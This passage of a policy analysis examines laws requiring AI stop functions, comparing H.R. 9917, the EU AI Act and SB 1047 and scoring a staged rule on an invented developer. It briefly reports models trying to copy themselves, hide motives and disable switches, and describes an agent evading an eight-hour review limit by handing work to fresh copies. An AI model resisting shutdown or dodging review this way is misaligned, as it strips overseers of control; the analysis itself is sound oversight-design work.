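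ICLE's argument for waiting also applies differently to a stop function. Waiting is valuable if people can act on what they learn, and they can do that only if they can still stop the system they are worried about. By ICLE's reasoning, a stop function might therefore be among the first things to require. ICLE's argument is still strong against prescribing a particular switch, which would be expensive to replace if it proved wrong.

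Some critics think the switch would add to the danger. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to a government-backed encryption chip of the 1990s that gave officials a way to read private messages. Security researchers criticized that design because anyone who obtained the officials' access could misuse it, and the government abandoned it. The comparison fits a remote switch in the government's hands much better than H.R. 9917, under which officials would order a company to use its own controls. But a common stop channel would pose a risk to the public that exhaust converters did not, because it would be a tempting target whoever ran it, and several leading models have obeyed fake stop requests in tests.

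A late stop function would matter less if officials could always cut the power, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully do so fast enough. The paper considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, where cutting power would be most useful. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Even then, officials might not know where the agent was running, and backup power might keep it going. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

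Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Klaassen and Frazier think lawmakers have not even settled who decides. Lieu argues that the present arrangement is worse than a law like H.R. 9917. He writes that in the June order against Anthropic, the government had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

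That is a good argument for preparing milder measures, which a drafter needs most during the lead time. A company could keep offering a model that drafts letters while it develops the missing stop, but it should not offer an agent that controls a power grid until the stop works. The public might accept such limits more readily than drivers accepted the seat-belt interlock. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

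### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Even a sensible requirement can do harm if it falls on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the companies agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the system to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, their profits are:

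developer: *δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²*

specialist: *(1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²*

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the cost of safety work, which rises steeply as a company does more. In this example, *r* = 2, *c₀* = *c₁* = 1 and *δ* = 1/2.

| Rule | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
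|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With no rule, each company adds half a unit. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.8, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The developer then earns a little more, the specialist earns much less, and the product is less safe than with no rule. A stricter limit on the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. With suitable limits on both, each company benefits from the other's work, and both earn more than with no rule.

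These figures keep the revenue split fixed. In the full model, the companies bargain over the split, and a second version also includes the system's performance. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire across a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit without the rules.

The model's assumptions matter a good deal for stop rules. It assumes that revenue rises with safety, but customers may pay little for protection against a rare disaster that mostly hurts other people. A developer that was already spending nothing on that protection cannot cut its spending. The model also lets the specialist replace any safety work the developer leaves out, but a hospital software firm cannot retrain another company's AI. Both companies in the model obey the rule, and neither has to invent anything.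 A drafter therefore can't use the model to judge whether forcing works, but it is a useful warning about whom to bind.

The EU's stop-button duty looks like the case in the second row of the table, because it binds the supplier of a finished system but not the developer of the underlying model. H.R. 9917 has the opposite gap, because it leaves out most of the companies that adapt the largest developers' models.

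### Other ways to get a stop function

A government can encourage the same research without a mandate by funding it. Public funding suits problems that nobody knows how to solve, because researchers don't have to meet a deadline or deliver a product. It is weaker at getting the results into use. From 1993 the American government and the three big carmakers ran a joint programme to develop a family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel. By 2000 they had built prototypes close to the target, but the carmakers never sold them. Toyota and Honda, which were outside the programme, were already selling hybrids by then.

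**Prizes** work best when anyone can see who has won. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and the best entry managed about seven. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course. A prize for halting every hidden copy of an agent across ten companies could have an equally clear winner, but if the task were to prove that a model will never resist being stopped, the judges would argue about what counts as proof.

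**Purchasing rules** can sustain a technology while regulation is stalled. In the mid-1980s the federal purchasing agency ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, when hardly any American cars had them. An agency buying AI services could likewise pay for a working stop channel and become its makers' first customer, but this would give the agency no control over models that developers keep for themselves.

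**Liability** makes companies pay for harm and lets them choose their precautions. It applies to new and internal models without a rule change. Kolt (2024) doubts that AI developers will bear the social cost of the harm they cause, and Arbel and colleagues add that victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular wrongdoer. A company worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most a twentieth of it. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers required a tested stop mechanism before offering cover, but they have little experience to base prices on.

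**Permission that depends on proof** is the strongest of these instruments. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a medicine works before they can sell it. They do the research because they want the sale, and the regulator does not have to predict when they will succeed. But if nobody can supply the proof, the requirement amounts to a ban. For AI, permission could also cover internal use. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing standards that fit every application are hard to write, and that licences may protect established companies from new competitors.

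| | No agreed theory | Models change | Use without sale | Outside suppliers | One failure may be disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public funding** | Good fit | Researchers need access to new models | No control | Pays them but finds no customers | No protection meanwhile |
| **Prizes** | Only for results judges can measure | Winning method may become outdated | No control | Attract them | No protection meanwhile |
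| **Purchasing rules** | Need a test | Contracts can require retesting | No control | Provide customers | Protect mainly the buyer |
| **Liability** | Needs no theory, but cause may be hard to prove | Follows each version | Covers it within the court's reach | Insurers may create demand | Pays afterwards, and only in part |
| **Permission** | May become a ban | Needs fast repeat approval | Can cover it | Creates strong demand | Protects best, if enforced |

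Funding seems the best way to work on resistance, because any deadline would be a guess. The money would achieve much more with access to leading models, because a university cannot test a training method on a large commercial agent unless the developer allows it.

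## Draft and score a staged AI stop rule

A staged rule groups stop functions by how ready they are and gives each group its own date, test and penalty. A single deadline would come too late for functions that companies already have and would be a guess for those that still need research. This example applies a staged rule to Tarnwick, an invented developer that earns $10 billion a year and runs 6,000 copies of its main model. Two hundred of its customers let its agents work on their systems. All figures for Tarnwick, its rivals and the rule are illustrative.

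Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that AI regulators start mostly with broad principles, supervise companies closely and write more detailed rules as safety practices mature. They worry that detailed rules quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking, but they accept that some requirements can be specific from the start. A staged rule can set exact numbers for functions that already exist and rely on supervision for those that still need research.

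### The rule

| | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | Within 30 minutes of a signed order, end outside access to a model and stop every listed copy, including internal and test copies | Within 10 minutes of a signed order, end agents' tasks at customers, cancel their passwords and leave unfinished work in a defined safe state, with failures in under 1% of tasks | Models ignore or obstruct a genuine stop order in under 0.1% of uses, and open-ended tasks halt safely |
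| **Test** | Two surprise drills a year, at random hours | 1,000 tasks at 50 randomly chosen customers | 3,000 trials without a failure, plus attempts by outside experts to provoke resistance |
| **Deadline** | 90 days after enactment | 24 months after enactment | Yearly milestones until reviewers think a date is realistic |
| **Ground for suspension** | None based on technology, though a drill may move by two weeks to protect a vital service | Once, for up to a year, if no developer can complete a named step | Reviewers may replace a milestone that proves misguided, but the limits stay |
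| **Interim limit** | No new models until the company passes a drill | Failures in under 2% of tasks, with the 50 largest customers connected first | No task over eight hours without human review, and no agent may create accounts, rent computers or control vital services |
| **Penalty** | 0.02% of yearly revenue per day | No new agent products, plus a fee that rises every three months | Tighter limits for companies that miss milestones |

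Stage one requires nothing new, so the statute can contain the drill procedure and developers don't have to wait for a regulator to write one. Tarnwick's daily fine would be $2 million, the same as H.R. 9917's maximum for violations other than defying an emergency order, but a company five times as large would pay $10 million.

Stage two also requires customers and cloud companies to accept a stop order and carry out their part of it. The regulator has six months to publish a tested version of the common interface. Developers then run it in shadow mode for six months and with volunteers for another six, and must keep false stops below one in 100,000 tasks. Volunteers may not be hard to find, since some companies already ask AI suppliers for stop provisions in their contracts, according to Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

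Six months for the interface may be optimistic. CyberScoop reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has not finished its security standards for agents. If the regulator is late, the stage two deadline moves by the same amount, up to a year. The European Commission proposed a similar link for the AI Act. According to Slaughter and May, the duties for systems such as recruitment software would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that supporting measures were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. The final law dropped the link and kept the latest date, so companies get the longest delay in the proposal even if the standards are ready sooner.

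Stage three starts with the limits on agents, which apply from the same day as stage one. The first milestone is to publish how often each large model resists a stop. Semafor reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch, so examiners should give each model a chance to do all three. In the second year, Tarnwick must let outside researchers try two published training methods on its largest agent. In the third year, it must repeat the better method on the agent's successor and report whether it still works.

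Tarnwick also has to give outside researchers half a percent of its computing time, which cloud records can confirm. Each year, a panel with no financial ties to developers applies the D.C. Circuit's three questions about diesel traps to each missing function. Once the panel can list the remaining steps and explain why developers should be able to finish them, the regulator sets a deadline for that function.

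### A failed drill, a request for delay and a disputed test

In month five, examiners send Tarnwick a stop order at 3:10 on a Sunday morning. Within 18 minutes, 5,960 copies have stopped. The other 40, which a research team runs on rented cloud machines, continue for three hours because the engineer on call has no access to the team's account. Tarnwick argues that stopping 99.3 percent of copies is a good result. Compliance depends on the slowest copy, so the regulator records a failure and publishes it.

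Tarnwick offers to revise its emergency manual, but the regulator accepts only another drill. The company gives its on-call staff access to the account and reports the repair six days after the failure. A surprise drill the following week succeeds, so the fine covers six days and comes to $12 million. If that drill had failed, the fine would have kept accumulating from the first failure. Under H.R. 9917, Tarnwick could have argued that a technical defect corrected within 30 days was not a violation.

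In month 18, Tarnwick asks to delay stage two by a year. It names one unfinished step, reversing half-finished changes in older databases. Its latest monthly report shows 31 failures in 1,000 tasks. The regulator demands results from the other four developers and from security firms. The best rival had 8 failures, too many to be confident that its true failure rate is under 1 percent. A small security firm has a tool that handles older databases at two customers. The review panel estimates that developers could adapt it in about six months. The regulator publishes that estimate and allows 30 days for objections.

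In month 21 the regulator postpones the 1 percent limit by six months for the whole industry. From month 24, every developer must meet the 2 percent interim limit, which allows up to 12 failures in 1,000 tasks. The best rival already meets it, but Tarnwick has to improve. Only six Tarnwick engineers worked on the problem before month 15, according to the company's records, so the regulator refuses Tarnwick its fee discount for serious effort. Tarnwick buys a licence for the security firm's tool and has 11 failures in the month 24 test.

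In month 30, examiners count 9 failures in 1,000 tasks. Tarnwick says it has passed because 0.9 percent is under 1 percent. But the published procedure requires 95 percent confidence that the true rate is under 1 percent, and 9 failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6 percent. To pass, Tarnwick could have had at most 4 failures. The rule should state that limit, since many readers would read "under 1 percent" as Tarnwick did.

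Tarnwick also argues that six of the failures, all at one retailer, were the retailer's fault. The regulator does not remove them from the count, because letting officials decide afterwards which failures matter would recreate the problem the Sixth Circuit found in the crash-dummy rule. Instead, examiners test the retailer's software against the reference system, and it works. They then set up a fresh copy using Tarnwick's instructions, and the stop order never reaches the agent. The instructions omit a necessary setting, so Tarnwick is responsible. If the retailer had ignored correct instructions, the test would still have shown an unreliable stop, but the retailer would have had to fix it.

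Tarnwick corrects the instructions and asks for another test. The earlier results no longer describe the system customers use, so examiners start a new count with new tasks. They allow a new count only after a change they can verify, so that a company can't keep retaking the test until it passes by chance. In month 32 Tarnwick has 3 failures and passes. The fee ends, and the company can sell new agent products again.

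### Scores for three laws

A rule that forces technology has to meet seven conditions. The table scores each text as if it were in force, with 0 for a condition it does not meet, 1 for a condition it partly meets and 2 for a condition it meets.

| Condition | H.R. 9917 | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A gap in technology** | 1: new detection of "use patterns" perhaps, but "shut down" is undefined | 1: a safe halt is a gap for complex agents only | 0: covers only copies the developer controls |
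| **A plausible route** | 1: clear for a described pattern, not for any the government may name | 1: clear for simple products, unknown for open-ended tasks | 2: developers and data centres have the tools |
| **An objective test** | 0: no advance test, time limit or failure rate | 0: no definition of a safe state | 1: audits against the developer's own protocol |
| **A believed deadline** | 1: CISA must act in 90 days but may define the functions loosely | 1: a fixed date, already moved by 16 months | 2: applies before training starts, with no postponement clause |
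| **A sufficient penalty** | 1: large for small companies, minor for the largest | 2: up to 3% of worldwide turnover | 1: fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
| **Checks in use** | 1: incident reports, and verification after an order | 1: monitoring after sale, but no drills | 1: yearly audits and protection for staff, but no drills |
| **Reliability and consent** | 0: no trials or limit on false stops | 1: the user controls the stop, but nobody has to try it in service | 0: no trials or limit on false stops |

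Adding up the scores would be misleading. SB 1047 gets full marks for a plausible route because it requires little that is new. A high penalty also can't make up for a missing test, because without the test a regulator could not show that a company had failed.

H.R. 9917's lowest scores are easy to explain, but its deadline is harder to judge, partly because companies have to guess whether the bill will pass. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026) reports that John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act in September. One senator can block such a request, so the defeat is weak evidence that most senators oppose a stop rule. Giella reports that Trump promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, but she also describes AI as one of the few areas with support in both parties. A developer could reasonably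 put off expensive work until the bill's chances are clearer.

On consent, the bill at least allows companies to appeal. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. These rights do little for a company that has already shut down its main product, or for its customers, who cannot appeal under the bill. CyberScoop also suggests that foreign governments may avoid American agents if the U.S. government can order them offline.

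Article 14 scores low on testing because of its wording. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires suppliers to build oversight measures into a product only "when technically feasible". It also lets them leave some measures to the customer. A supplier could argue that a safe halt for its agent is not feasible and tell the customer to supervise the agent instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes one improvement. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most products built on the supplier's own general-purpose model, and the amendments clarify its powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. The office could use those powers to watch a stop in operation, but the Act does not require it to.

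SB 1047 has the strongest paperwork requirements of the three. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a developer to state when it would order a full shutdown, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Auditors would have seen unredacted documents, but the developer would have chosen and paid the auditors. The bill also would not have required anyone to operate the shutdown switch.

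Its fines were also low. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that cost was $1 billion, the fine could not exceed $100 million, less than the $150 million cost of research in the example in section 6. A court could also have ordered a developer to comply.

### Amendments that would change a score

Four amendments would do most for H.R. 9917:

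- Define "shut down" to include ending agents' tasks and cancelling their passwords within a fixed time, and give customers and cloud companies their own duties. This would raise the score for a gap in technology to 2.
- Require surprise drills with published limits on time and failures. The scores for an objective test and checks in use would both rise to 2.
- Set the maximum fine as a share of revenue and remove the 30-day excuse for a stop that fails. The penalty would then score 2.
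- Require field trials, a limit on false stops and a tested fallback before the harder functions become compulsory. Reliability and consent would score at least 1, and 2 if customers kept the function switched on.

Removing the bill's exclusion for tests and covering developers of unreleased models would not change a score, but might matter more than some changes that would. Without these two changes, the bill could miss another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

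A separate law could require the drills. Lieu is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. It would help H.R. 9917 only if it required tests of the stop functions themselves, since a general audit might not cover them.

Europe could improve Article 14 without amending the Act. If the technical standard defined a safe state for common tasks and set a maximum failure rate, the score for an objective test would rise to 1, but not to 2, because companies may choose other ways to comply. The deadline would score higher if the Act also covered systems sold before the new date.

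California could raise SB 1047's score for an objective test to 2 by replacing "promptly" with a number of minutes and requiring a drill. Extending the duty to agents on customers' systems would raise the bill's score for a gap in technology but lower its score for a plausible route, since developers would need help from other companies. A state that revived the bill might also face a federal obstacle in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, published an outline in November that would keep state laws that protect people better, but no bill text has followed.

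### Whether stage three would ever end

The strongest objection to staging is that stage three could become a permanent exemption. The panel might report every year that the research is promising but unfinished, while developers profit from agents that cannot be reliably stopped.

Europe's transition rules for high-risk AI already come close to exempting older systems. Orrick explains that most high-risk systems sold before the new deadline will have to comply only if their suppliers substantially modify them afterwards. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that hiring software sold before December 2, 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless it changes substantially. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid making substantial changes to old products.

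The staged rule avoids that problem because its limits apply to every model from the same day, including old models and those a developer uses only internally. Supporters of staging could reply that the limits also give developers a reason to finish the research, since only a successful stop function would lift the limits on their agents. Whether that is true depends on how much developers lose under the limits.

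Suppose meeting the stage three target would earn Tarnwick an extra $600 million in profit a year for four years, or $2.4 billion in total. A research project to meet it costs $200 million and has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $240 million, or $40 million after costs. If the regulator relaxes the limits enough to halve the extra profit, the expected gain falls to $120 million and the project has an expected loss of $80 million.

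The same limits encourage lobbying. A $20 million campaign with a 5 percent chance of getting the limits repealed would be worth $100 million after costs, more than twice as much as the research. Tarnwick could do both, but a company choosing where to spend its next dollar might well prefer the campaign. Stricter limits raise the value of both research and lobbying, so strictness alone doesn't solve the problem.

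A drafter can make lobbying less attractive by letting the regulator relax a limit only after a developer passes the test, and requiring a legislative vote for any other change. Lobbying would be less likely to succeed but could still work, as carmakers showed when Congress repeatedly moved the exhaust deadlines. Tightening the limits every year for everyone would be a mistake, because the rule would eventually ban products that many people depend on and the legislature would step in. The limits should tighten only for developers that skip the required work, not for those that do the work but whose experiments fail.

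Tarnwick could also try to get around the eight-hour limit by having its agent stop after seven hours and 59 minutes and pass its notes to a fresh copy, which would continue the task without anyone checking it. The limit therefore applies to the whole task, however many copies work on it. Examiners would need the cloud company's records to connect those copies, and would probably miss some.

Interim limits therefore address the danger better than the delay. They can keep unproven agents away from power grids and hospital equipment even if the research never succeeds, but only if the regulator enforces them. They cannot ensure that a developer keeps looking for a solution, so the rule also requires the developer to give outside researchers computing time and access to its largest agent. The limits should stay in place if those researchers also fail.
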